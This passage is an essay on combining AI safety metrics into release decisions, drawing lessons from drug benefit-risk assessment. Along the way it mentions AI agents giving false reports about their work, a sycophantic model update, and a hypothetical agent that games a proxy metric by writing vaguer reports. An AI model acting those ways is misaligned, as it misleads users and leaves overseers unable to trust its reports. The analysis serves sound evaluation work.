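| Prompt injections | 5% to 0% | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| False reports | 2% to 0% | 6 | 50 | 20 |
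| Self-harm violations | 1% to 0% | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Weighted average | | | 46 | 41 |

The incumbent wins, as before. Suppose a colleague then widens the self-harm range to 5% to 0% but keeps its weight at 10. The two models' values on self-harm become 90 and 84, their averages become 62 and 66, and the candidate wins, although neither the models nor the stated weights have changed. To keep the same preferences, the colleague should have raised the weight to 50, because the new range is five times as wide. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats this attention to ranges as the critical element of the method.

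Asking people how important each effect is can go badly wrong. PROTECT, a research project coordinated by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), tested methods for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines. For rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, a few members of the study team rated the importance of each effect from 0 to 10. PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* reports that only two people rated death, one giving it 0 and the other 10. The average was 5, below the average of 7 for anxiety. Perhaps the person who gave 0 doubted that rimonabant caused deaths, but a weight should express how bad an effect is, and the data on how often it happens belong elsewhere in the model.

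In the resulting model, which put 42.5% of the weight on benefits and 57.5% on risks, a placebo scored slightly higher than rimonabant. Rimonabant would have scored higher with about 44% of the weight on benefits. Three people had rated benefits as a whole, and if one of them had given a rating one point higher, the weight would have reached 43.9%. European regulators withdrew rimonabant's authorisation in January 2009 on the ground that its risks outweighed its benefits (Juhaeri, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2011, *Wave 1 Case Study Report*), but this model is weak support for that decision.

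Sensitivity analysis can also make a weight easier to defend. In the AI example, if the other three weights stay at 1, 1 and 3, the incumbent wins whenever the self-harm weight is above about 5.7. People who would choose 7, 10 or 20 can therefore agree on the decision.

The test data may not be good enough to support the weighted total of +1.3, though. With 1,000 prompts per metric for each model, the total has a standard error of about 4.0. Most of that error comes from the self-harm metric, because its weight of 10 also multiplies its noise by 10. The developer would need about 26,000 prompts per metric for each model for a difference of 1.3 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. Rare, serious failures tend to have both the highest weights and the least certain rates, so a weighted score can easily depend mostly on chance.

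### A drug that scored better than a placebo

PROTECT's study of efalizumab was more careful. European regulators had approved the drug in 2004 for moderate to severe psoriasis. In February 2009, the EMA's expert committee recommended suspending it after some patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a serious brain disease. In December 2011, seven members of the study team met for a day to model the decision as it had looked in early 2009. At least two worked for Merck Serono, including the doctor who had been responsible for the drug's safety when it was suspended.

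The group used 15 criteria, five for benefits and ten for harms. These were among the most important:

| Criterion | Range | Efalizumab | Placebo | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose psoriasis score fell by 75% | 0% to 60% | 29.5% | 2.7% | 100 |
| Patients a doctor judged clear or almost clear | 0% to 40% | 29.5% | 5.1% | 80 |
| Improvement in quality-of-life score | 0 to 10 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 80 |
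| Cases of PML | 5 to 0 | 3 | 0 | 50 |

The hardest comparison was between the first criterion and the last. After considerable debate, the group decided that reducing PML cases from five to none mattered half as much as raising the share of patients with the large improvement from 0% to 60%, though not everyone accepted this ratio. Across all 15 criteria, benefits received 78% of the weight and harms 22%.

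Efalizumab scored 51 out of 100 and the placebo 31. Large changes to most individual weights did not change which scored higher. The exception was the weight on PML. When the group doubled it to equal the weight on the 75% improvement, the scores were 43 and 42.

Phillips and Zafiropoulos don't conclude that the regulators were wrong. The group couldn't reconstruct which data the regulators had relied on or how they had judged that data. It also had no data on one option open in 2009, limiting treatment to two years. This may have mattered a great deal, because the study measured the main benefit at 12 weeks, but the main harm appeared after more than three years. PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* acknowledges that no method gives clear guidance for such different timescales. AI developers have the same problem if they measure helpfulness in single conversations but emotional dependence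 takes months to develop.

Still, the model was more useful for locating the disagreement than for producing the score of 51. Someone who wanted to suspend efalizumab on this evidence had to give PML more than twice the weight the group gave it, add a missing harm, or dispute the data.

### Grounding weights in expected harm

The group measured improvement as a percentage of patients but PML as a number of cases. This makes the weight hard to interpret, because three cases among 3,000 patients would be a much greater danger to each patient than three among 300,000. A better comparison takes account of how many people are exposed. For an AI model, the equivalent is

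expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity,

where exposure is the number of times a situation arises and severity is the average harm per failure. The weight on a failure rate is then exposure multiplied by severity.

A developer can turn the earlier guesses about weapons and self-harm into weights by comparing the deaths they imply. On those guesses, each percentage point of self-harm violations means 10 deaths a year, and each point of successful weapons-related jailbreaks means 0.005 attacks. If an attack kills 1,000 people, self-harm should have twice the weight of weapons. If it kills a million, weapons should have 500 times the weight of self-harm. The example's weights of 10 for self-harm and 1 for weapons would be right only if an attack killed about 200 people, which someone who chose them to protect vulnerable users might not realize they had assumed.

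Developers can measure the failure rate best of the three quantities, but it has to describe the same situations as the exposure figure. Multiplying GPT-5.5's 18% failure rate on hard harassment prompts by the total number of ChatGPT replies would overstate the number of violations more than 300-fold, judging by OpenAI's estimate for ordinary use.

Usage data can give a reasonable estimate of exposure for common subjects such as self-harm. Attacks are harder to count because attackers disguise their requests. The release itself can also change exposure. The candidate reduces the success rate of prompt injections from 4.0% to 1.5%, but if people find it more useful and so let it read three times as many emails and web pages, the number of successful injections will rise by about an eighth.

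Severity is usually the least certain estimate. A developer could follow up a sample of false reports and find out how many wasted an hour of the user's time and how many hid a loss of data. It will rarely learn what happened to someone after a bad reply about self-harm, and it has no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. The estimates also need a common unit, so somebody has to decide how much lost work is as bad as an injury.

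A failure may also do no harm if somebody catches it. In their system for a bank, Ali and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying the rate of unsupported statements, the share of them that human reviewers miss, the number of tasks and the loss per error. They suggest planting errors in drafts to measure what share reviewers miss. They suspect that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves. If so, halving the error rate would reduce harm by less than half. For example, if the error rate fell from 4% to 2% while the share reviewers missed rose from 30% to 50%, the rate of uncaught errors would fall only from 1.2% to 1.0%.

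Expected-harm weights are most useful for frequent, recoverable failures such as false reports, because the developer can check its estimates against what happens. For rare catastrophes, they are mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on a guessed estimate.

### Should gains make up for losses?

A weighted score is fully *compensatory*, meaning that a large enough gain on some metrics can make up for any loss on another. With the weights of 1, 1, 3 and 10, the incumbent's total is 14. A model with no failures on the first three metrics and a 1.3% rate of self-harm violations would score 13 and win, even though its violation rate is more than double the incumbent's. With equal weights, such a model could break the self-harm policy 7% of the time, 14 times as often as the incumbent, and still win.

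Drug researchers have the same worry. Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score*, compare two hypothetical drugs, giving risk three times as much weight as benefit. A linear score rates a drug that helps nobody and harms 9% of patients above one that helps 30% and harms 20%, by 0.6825 to 0.6750. They also cite the antibiotic telithromycin. The US Food and Drug Administration removed sinusitis from its approved uses after reports of liver failure and other serious reactions, yet a PROTECT analysis with a linear score later found the drug clearly better than its comparators for that condition.

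Their remedy is the *Scale Loss Score*, which replaces the weighted sum with

loss = Σ (1/*u*ᵢ)^*w*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the option's value on criterion *i*, from 0 to 1. Lower is better. As a value approaches 0, its term grows without limit, so an option at the worst end of any range has an infinite loss and can't win. Another remedy is to multiply the values instead of adding them, which gives any such option a score of zero.

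These formulas can change the result in the AI example. With the earlier ranges and equal swing weights, the candidate wins on the linear average, by 47.5 to 45. The incumbent wins on the Scale Loss Score, where lower is better, with 5.01 against the candidate's 5.14, because the candidate is near the bottom of two ranges and the incumbent is near the bottom of only one. Multiplying the values also favours the incumbent.

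Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, simulated many pairs of treatments and found that the Scale Loss Score and the product gave more intuitive recommendations than the linear score in most scenarios. This is some evidence for those two methods, but intuitions about drugs may not carry over to AI. The same patient gets a drug's benefits and bears its risks, so it makes sense to ask whether the benefit is worth the risk to that patient, and a drug with no benefit is pointless. A model's failures, however, mostly affect different people at different times.

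For independent failures, the harm is also roughly proportional to the rate. Cutting self-harm violations from 0.9% to 0.8% prevents as many bad replies as cutting them from 0.2% to 0.1%. The linear score treats the two improvements as equal, but the Scale Loss Score gives far more credit for the first. A developer who cares about the number of people harmed has no obvious reason to favor the first. There is a better reason when harm grows faster than the failure rate. For example, criminals may ignore a model that they can hijack once in 1,000 attempts but build a business around one that they can hijack once in 20. The developer can allow for this with a curved value function for that metric, as the efalizumab group did for PML.

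The Scale Loss Score also depends heavily on where each range ends, as Saint-Hilary and colleagues acknowledge. If the developer had set the worst acceptable rate of self-harm violations at 0.8% instead of 1%, the candidate's loss would have been infinite. The end of each range is in effect an absolute limit. It seems clearer to state these limits separately and use an ordinary weighted score for the models that meet them. This also avoids penalising models for being close to a limit they have met, which is better unless the developer has a reason to want that penalty.

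### Balanced models that no weights can select

Suppose three models score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two safety criteria, with higher scores better. None dominates another. If the first criterion has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the models' totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is 5 or more, so no linear weights rank the balanced model first, even if a developer prefers it because a score of 0 on either criterion seems unacceptable. The product formula would choose it, since the other two models' products are zero.

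A balanced model that scored (6, 6), however, would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. The linear score rules out (4, 4) because sending a random half of all conversations to each of the extreme models would give a better average, (5, 5).

With medicines, a mixture does little for the patient who gets the wrong drug, but with AI models it may be a realistic option. If the first criterion concerns agents at work and the second concerns people in distress, the developer could send each kind of conversation to the model that handles it well and get close to (10, 10). The linear score's higher ranking of specialised models is then reasonable, but only if the developer can tell the conversations apart. A developer that has to choose a single model for everyone needs another way to exclude the two extremes, such as an absolute limit.

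### When people can't agree on weights

When people can't agree on weights, a developer can use *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA). The developer draws many sets of weights at random, scores the options with each set and reports how often each option scores highest. The developer can also draw the test results at random from within their margins of error.

PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* describes a comparison of three weight-loss drugs and a placebo on five criteria, with 100,000 draws. One of the drugs, sibutramine, came first in 74% of draws when the weights could take any value, in 82% when the team specified only a range for each weight or only their order, and in 83% when it fixed them exactly. The team's inputs were inconsistent, because its ranking put gastrointestinal side effects last of the five criteria and its fixed weights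 put them second. Sibutramine still came first most often with either input.

In the AI example, the result depends a lot on the order of the weights. These figures use the ranges from the swing-weight table and assume that every set of weights that fits the stated order is equally likely and that the measured failure rates are exact.

| Order of the swing weights, highest first | Share of weightings that favour the candidate |
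|---|---|
| No order specified | 54% |
| Weapons, self-harm, prompt injections, false reports | 96% |
| Weapons, self-harm, false reports, prompt injections | 54% |
| Self-harm, weapons, false reports, prompt injections | 0.4% |

If the release committee agrees that self-harm comes first, weapons second and false reports third, it doesn't need to discuss the weights further, because the incumbent wins under almost any weights in that order. If it agrees that weapons come first and self-harm second, it should discuss whether prompt injections matter more than false reports. The candidate almost always wins if they do; otherwise, the committee will need more precise weights.

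The 54% in the first row is the share of randomly drawn weightings that favor the candidate, not the probability that the candidate is safer or the share of people who would choose it. Nobody would defend many of these weightings, such as those that give nearly all the weight to false reports. The share also depends on the ranges, and would be 88% if all four ran from 5% to 0%. A developer who draws weights at random therefore still has to think about the ranges.

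### Can an AI safety index justify a release?

Several organisations already publish combined safety scores for AI models, using methods much simpler than a full decision analysis. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that gives every dimension equal weight. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index's refusal-weighted score combines four public evaluations with Artificial Analysis's own test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

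Artificial Analysis designed the index to help users and decision-makers choose models. It deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, child safety and offensive hacking. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It also leaves deception and sycophancy for later versions. The behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore have had little effect on that model's score, and the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update would have had little effect on its score either. In the invented example, an index with this scope would cover weapons and self-harm but not false reports, so it would miss one of the candidate's two regressions.

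The index also measures slightly different things for different models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker would face. This is a sensible way to compare the danger from each model in the form people can get it. But a developer could raise its score by tightening a filter even if the model behind it got worse.

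AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives grades instead of a weighted average. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard and counts how many of a system's answers break the benchmark's rules. Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. The top grade, "Excellent", is absolute and requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers break the rules.

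Even that standard, if it applies to the total, lets good results on some hazards offset bad results on others. Suppose each of the 12 hazards had an equal share of the prompts. A system could break the rules on nearly 1.2% of the prompts about one hazard and still have an overall violation rate just under 0.1%, if it had no violations on the other 11. The lower grades also share a weakness with non-regression gates, because a system graded "Good" may not be safe enough if the reference system is unsafe.

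Averages can hide much larger differences between categories. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, reported overall safety scores ranging from 52.4% to 86.2%. The models' mean score was 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Those models are now old, but an overall score could hide a similar gap today. Scale AI partly avoids this problem on its FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on how readily they produce harmful content and showing their over-refusal scores separately, in parentheses.

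A ranking can also depend on weights that suit one buyer but not another. In the bank's trial, Ali and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5, which made fewer unsupported statements, with Llama 4, which missed fewer required policy items. With equal weights, Llama scored 2.59 and Gemini 2.45. With more weight on accuracy, Gemini scored 2.62 and Llama 2.37. The bank could choose between them by deciding which kind of mistake is worse for it. The publisher of a public index has to choose one set of weights for users with very different needs, and a developer who relies on the index adopts those weights without examining them.

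Some indices rate companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices to put reputational pressure on them. A good grade may be a reason to trust a company's testing in general, but it isn't evidence about a particular release candidate.

A high position in a ranking can't justify a release, because the safest of 50 models may still be too dangerous and the index may omit the behaviour that got worse. An outside index is more useful as a warning. If the candidate scores clearly lower than the incumbent on an evaluation that the developer didn't design, the developer should find out which component fell before releasing the model. A higher score is weaker evidence, particularly if the developer trained the model with the index in mind.

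A developer's own weighted score can do more, because the developer can choose metrics that cover what it knows about the candidate and base the weights on its own users. The score is best suited to choosing between models that have already met the absolute limits, when the remaining differences involve frequent, recoverable harms. If the candidate in the example spared some users a few minutes of lost work but caused others to lose a few, adding up the minutes would be a good way to decide, though it would be a poor way to judge whether fewer lost minutes justify a higher chance of a pandemic.

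## How drug regulators weigh a benefit against a new harm

Drug regulators have decades of experience with products that improve one outcome and worsen another. In such cases, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) put the evidence into a standard format, then make a judgement and explain it. They don't normally use a weighted score to decide.

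### The FDA's framework

US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective for the use described on its label. All drugs can do harm, so in practice "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) divides the assessment into four subjects:

- the condition, including how serious it is and whom it affects;
- current treatments, including how well they work and which patients can't use them;
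- the drug's benefit, including how large it is, how long it lasts and how well the trials measured it;
- the drug's risks, including how severe, likely and reversible they are, and what doctors can do to manage them.

For each subject, reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion.

The first two subjects, the disease and its existing treatments, can decide the case even though neither is about the new drug. The FDA tolerates more risk, and more uncertainty, when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative. It tolerates less when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease. In an AI release, the incumbent corresponds to the current treatment. A regression may be worth accepting if the incumbent has a dangerous flaw that the candidate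 fixes, but not if the incumbent works well.

Reviewers also consider whether patients can tell early that a drug is working. Someone whose painkiller doesn't help can stop taking it and avoid further risk, but someone taking a drug to prevent heart attacks can't feel whether it has prevented one. Similarly, AI users notice an unhelpful answer more easily than a false report that everything went well.

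The FDA also uses evidence from patients, including which treatments they prefer, which benefits matter most to them and what risks they would accept in return. If a drug would do more harm than good across the intended population, the FDA won't approve it just because some patients want it. But it may approve the drug for a smaller group if doctors can identify the people who would benefit.

AI developers have plenty of data on what users like, but much of it doesn't show which trade-offs users would accept. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for its sycophantic GPT-4o update recorded whether people liked a reply, but nobody had asked those users whether they would accept worse advice in exchange for more flattery.

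### Europe's effects table

European regulators must refuse a drug unless they consider its balance of benefits and risks favourable. They used to give little explanation of how they had judged this balance. For example, Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, quotes the 1995 decision on the cancer drug docetaxel, where the EMA's expert committee agreed that the application had enough clinical data to support safety and efficacy.

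The EMA began a project in 2009 to make these judgements more consistent, more transparent and easier to audit. Its early work produced a model, described in *Pharmaceutical Executive*, that separates favourable effects, unfavourable effects and the uncertainty about each. The *effects table* puts these on a page or two, with one row per effect. Each row gives a short description, the unit of measurement, the results for the drug and the comparison treatment, and the main uncertainties. During the pilot, both lead reviewers for a drug prepared a table and updated it as the review went on, according to EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014).

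Pignatti's *EMA benefit/risk project* includes a sample table with rates of serious infection between 5.2% and 6.8%, and a note that the drug's mechanism could make infections more likely. For possible harms with no rate to report, such as tumours, the table uses a judgement on a scale from 0 to 100, so readers can see which figures come from counting patients and which from expert opinion.

### Judgement or a formula?

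Neither format includes a rule for how many infections are as bad as one tumour. In 1998, an international council of medical science organisations complained that there was "no defined and tested algorithm" for combining benefits and risks, according to an EMA report on decision methods. EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) still contrasts the FDA's qualitative approach with methods that assign weights. The EMA has explored such methods, for example in the model of efalizumab, but it hasn't made a total score the test for approval.

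The best argument for using judgement rather than a formula is that the same effect matters more for some drugs than for others. Hair loss is a minor drawback in a drug that cures cancer but a serious one in a drug for mild acne, so a formula would need new weights for almost every disease. Reviewers also have to judge how far to trust each result. A formula could give less weight to a badly run trial, but someone would still have to decide how much less.

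The best argument for quantifying the trade-off is that reviewers who rely on judgement can leave unstated how much weight they give each benefit and harm. Two reviewers might agree on every figure in an effects table and still reach opposite decisions, with neither able to say where they differ. Unstated weights also make it hard to check whether an agency has treated two similar drugs alike.

As a compromise, reviewers can use sensitivity analysis to find the weight that would change the decision, then judge whether that weight is plausible. The cases of rofecoxib and prasugrel show how much this can clarify a decision if the underlying counts are right.

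### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. In the VIGOR trial, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen. The two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on rofecoxib had confirmed ulcers, bleeding or similar problems in the stomach or upper gut, compared with 121 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

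Bombardier and colleagues reported these results in a way that made them hard to compare. They gave stomach events per 100 patient-years but heart attacks as a percentage of patients. They also gave a relative risk of 0.5 for stomach events and 0.2 for heart attacks, but the first was the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, and the second was the reverse. Both are below one, so a hurried reader might have thought both favored rofecoxib.

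The trial paper also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, according to *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by three editors of the journal that had published it. A subpoenaed memo indicated that at least two of the trial paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. The corrected count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen.

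With that correction, all the results can go into the same unit.

| Events per 1,000 patient-years | Naproxen | Rofecoxib | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach and upper-gut events | 45 | 21 | −24 |
| Complicated events (perforation, obstruction, severe bleeding) | 14 | 6 | −8 |
| Heart attacks | 1.5 | 7.4 | +5.9 |

The events in the first row include those in the second. If we compare all stomach events with heart attacks, rofecoxib prevented four events for each heart attack it added. If we count only complicated stomach events, the numbers are close, and rofecoxib would be the worse drug if a heart attack were more than about a third worse than a complicated stomach event. The uncertainty was large because there were only 24 heart attacks in total. Curfman and colleagues give a relative risk of 5 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20).

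Bombardier and colleagues had foreseen that the drugs might differ in this way, because naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump into a clot and rofecoxib doesn't. Independent committees therefore reviewed the heart attacks and strokes, but the researchers planned to analyze the results later, together with those of other trials. They specified no separate analysis of these events for VIGOR, although they had a detailed plan for measuring the benefit they hoped to find.

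According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen whatever the reason, so the explanation matters mainly to someone choosing between rofecoxib and no drug. VIGOR could not test it because the trial had no placebo group.

A later trial, APPROVe, did compare rofecoxib with a placebo, to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Long-term users had about twice the risk of a heart attack, according to CMAJ (2004). The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. The FDA had received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but rofecoxib's label didn't change until April 2002.

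When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, the FDA told patients that the risk to any individual was very small, but small individual risks can add up to a great deal of harm. At the rate in VIGOR, a million people taking rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would have about 5,900 more heart attacks. The real figure was probably different, since patients in VIGOR took twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. AI developers should likewise be careful about calling a failure rate low when hundreds of millions of people use the product.

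### Prasugrel and bleeding

Prasugrel prevents clots by keeping platelets from clumping, which also makes bleeding harder to stop. *Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues, 2007) reports TRITON-TIMI 38, a trial that compared prasugrel with clopidogrel, an older drug of the same type. The trial included 13,608 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina who were due to have a blocked artery opened.

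Over 15 months, 9.9% of patients on prasugrel died of cardiovascular causes or had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke, compared with 12.1% on clopidogrel. Major bleeding unrelated to bypass surgery was more common on prasugrel (2.4% against 1.8%), and 21 patients had fatal bleeding, compared with five on clopidogrel. Slightly fewer patients died overall on prasugrel (188 against 197), but that difference could easily be chance.

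Wiviott and colleagues estimate that using prasugrel instead of clopidogrel prevented 23 heart attacks and caused six additional major bleeds for every 1,000 patients. On those figures, clopidogrel would be preferable only if a major bleed were nearly four times as bad as a heart attack. Reviewers can judge whether a bleed is that bad without working out an exact ratio.

The researchers had also specified a measure of overall benefit before the trial, which was the share of patients who died or had a heart attack, stroke or major bleed. That share was 12.2% on prasugrel and 13.9% on the comparison drug. Specifying the measure in advance prevented the researchers from choosing the outcomes after seeing the results, but the measure gave a death the same weight as a bleed that the patient survived.

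Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA About Safety of Prasugrel (Effient)* disputes the value of the main benefit, arguing that many of the heart attacks showed up only as raised enzyme levels around the time of the procedure and probably matter less than heart attacks with symptoms. The timing gives this some support, since 332 of the trial's 1,095 non-fatal heart attacks occurred within the first hour, according to the FDA's *Summary Review* (Unger, 2009). If only six of the 23 prevented heart attacks mattered much to patients, the benefit and the harm would be about equal in number. Putting outcomes in the same unit therefore helps only if the events in each category are similarly serious.

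It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a new drug, because a stronger dose of the old one might have provided some of it. Every drug of this kind that prevents more clots also causes more bleeding, much as a lower threshold for refusing requests stops more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Wiviott and colleagues used the standard dose of clopidogrel, but many doctors had already started giving a larger first dose. Prasugrel inhibits platelets more strongly than even a higher dose of clopidogrel, but the trial that established this was too small to compare heart attack rates.

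The average result also concealed a group that prasugrel harmed. These are the rates of death, heart attack, stroke or major bleeding:

| Patients | Clopidogrel | Prasugrel | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke (518) | 16.0% | 23.0% | 70 more |
| No earlier stroke or mini-stroke (13,090) | 13.8% | 11.8% | 20 fewer |
| All patients (13,608) | 13.9% | 12.2% | 17 fewer |

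Fewer than 4% of patients were in the first group, so even a large harm to them barely changed the average. Wiviott and colleagues found no overall benefit for patients aged 75 or over, or patients weighing less than 60 kg.

The investigators looked for these groups only after seeing that the drug had increased bleeding, and called the analysis exploratory. Anyone who examines enough subgroups will find one that does badly by chance. But earlier studies had linked this kind of intensive treatment to brain bleeds in stroke patients, and in this trial six stroke patients had brain bleeds on prasugrel and none did on clopidogrel. Excluding these patients would also do them little harm, since they could take clopidogrel instead. It was reasonable to act on weaker evidence than the FDA would require to approve a new use.

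The FDA approved prasugrel in July 2009, after an 18-month review with several delays, according to Perrone (2009) in *FDA clears Eli Lilly's blood thinner Effient*. The drug's label (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*) carries a boxed warning about bleeding. Under the label, doctors should not give the drug to anyone who has had a stroke or mini-stroke, and generally should not give it to patients aged 75 or over unless they have diabetes or have had a heart attack.

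FDA staff disagreed about the terms for approving prasugrel. One reviewer recommended approval with a boxed warning about cancer and a 30-day limit on treatment, because new solid cancers were over 40% more common on the drug. Wiviott and colleagues had suggested that they saw extra colon cancers because bleeding sent more patients to doctors, who then found tumours that were already there. Readers can examine this disagreement because the agency published its reviewers' reasons, including some it didn't follow.

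### When the proxy improves and patients die

Heart attacks and bleeds are outcomes that patients care about in themselves. Researchers often measure something easier, a *surrogate* or proxy, and assume that improving it will improve the outcome. This assumption was wrong in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had a plausible reason to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST first gave 2,309 patients one of three such drugs, and 75% responded. It then randomly assigned the responders to continue the drug or switch to a placebo, so the drug had worked for everyone in the main trial, judging by the proxy of fewer extra beats.

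The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) reported that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the warning sign but raised the death rate from 3.0% to 7.7%. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. They later ended a second trial, which tested the remaining drug, moricizine, because more patients taking it died of heart problems in the first two weeks of treatment and it was unlikely to improve long-term survival.

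The proxy did predict death in untreated patients, but a measure can predict an outcome without causing it, and a drug can affect the outcome in ways other than changing the measure. Watching for non-fatal harms wouldn't have revealed the danger either, because problems such as fainting, repeat heart attacks and heart failure were about as common on the drugs as on the placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat these patients solely to suppress the extra beats.

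Almost every AI safety metric is a proxy of this kind. Suppose a developer trains an agent to make fewer false statements about its work, and the agent learns to write vaguer reports. The rate of false reports would fall, but users would know less about what the agent had done and might miss more of its mistakes. An improvement on a proxy is good evidence only if there is reason to think that the same kind of change also reduces harm. If the score improves but a real outcome gets worse, for example because more users lose data, the developer should give the real outcome more weight.

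### What AI developers can copy

An AI developer could produce an effects table for every release. Here is one for the invented example, assuming the developer tested each model on 1,000 prompts per metric. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the change.

| Effect | Incumbent | Candidate | Change (points) | Main uncertainty beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks | 2.0% | 1.0% | −2.1 to +0.1 | How much the answers would help an attacker |
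| Prompt injections | 4.0% | 1.5% | −3.9 to −1.1 | How many attacks users will face |
| False reports | 1.0% | 1.6% | −0.4 to +1.6 | How many hide a serious loss |
| Self-harm violations | 0.5% | 0.8% | −0.4 to +1.0 | Whether a few users bear most of the harm |

Only the improvement on prompt injections is clearly more than chance. The halved jailbreak rate is compatible with no improvement, even though it looked like the best reason to release the candidate. The two regressions are just as uncertain. A developer who saw this table would probably want to run more tests before debating how to weight the metrics.

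The prasugrel trial suggests dividing each row by type of user as well. If teenagers had 5% of the self-harm conversations in the test and accounted for the whole 0.3-point rise, their violation rate would have gone up by six points. The developer should choose the main groups before testing, because otherwise it could search for a group that supports the decision it already favours.

Developers could also publish their reasons, including disagreements, as the FDA does. In a column of conclusions like the FDA's, a developer would have to write, for instance, that it accepted more emotional dependence among users under 18 because it considered the gain for other users larger. If it were embarrassed to publish that reason, it might reconsider the decision.

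### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The first difference is in the evidence. Drug researchers randomly assign people to treatments and count heart attacks and deaths. AI developers also run randomised A/B tests, but these mostly measure ratings, usage and policy violations, because serious harms are too rare or too hard to trace.

Earlier guesses about self-harm show how hard it would be to measure deaths directly. If one violation in 1,000 contributes to a death, the incumbent would contribute to five deaths per million conversations about self-harm and the candidate to eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the one-sided 5% level, researchers would need about nine million such conversations with each model, even if they knew which deaths the models had contributed to. No trial is possible for an AI-assisted pandemic. AI developers therefore have to rely on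 proxies far more than drug regulators do, and can rarely run a trial that would show that a proxy is misleading.

AI products also change more than drugs do, although prasugrel did change. Late in its development, Eli Lilly discovered that up to 86% of the active ingredient was changing from one chemical form to another. Unger describes how FDA reviewers then compared heart attacks and bleeding across batches. In patients who also took drugs to reduce stomach acid, the most affected tablets took about 20 minutes longer to reach full effect, but the reviewers found no clinically important difference. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model's instructions or filters in an afternoon, and OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use under one name. An assessment of an AI model therefore goes out of date unless the developer repeats the relevant tests after each change.

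Consent is a bigger problem when weighing a model's benefits against its harms, because they mostly fall on different people. A patient who takes prasugrel accepts a higher risk of bleeding in return for a lower risk of a heart attack, and can discuss both with a doctor. Someone killed in an attack planned with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot or agreed to the risk.

Some drugs also affect people who don't take them. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, it counts addiction and overdoses among people who were never prescribed them as well as among patients. For vaccines and treatments for infectious diseases, it considers how the disease spreads to others. Opioids are therefore a better model than prasugrel for a chatbot that could help someone build a weapon. But the FDA can learn from records of past overdoses, whereas an AI developer largely has to guess at the danger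 to third parties.

Finally, the FDA decides whether a company can sell a drug, and its reviewers examine the trial data themselves. For prasugrel, the agency inspected three large trial sites that had reported especially favourable results. This independent review matters because published results can be incomplete. The journal article on the VIGOR trial left out some heart attacks, but the FDA made updated figures public in 2001, four years before the journal's editors published their correction. By contrast, an AI developer usually chooses and runs the tests, interprets the results and writes the system card, although outside testers such as SecureBio examine parts of some models.

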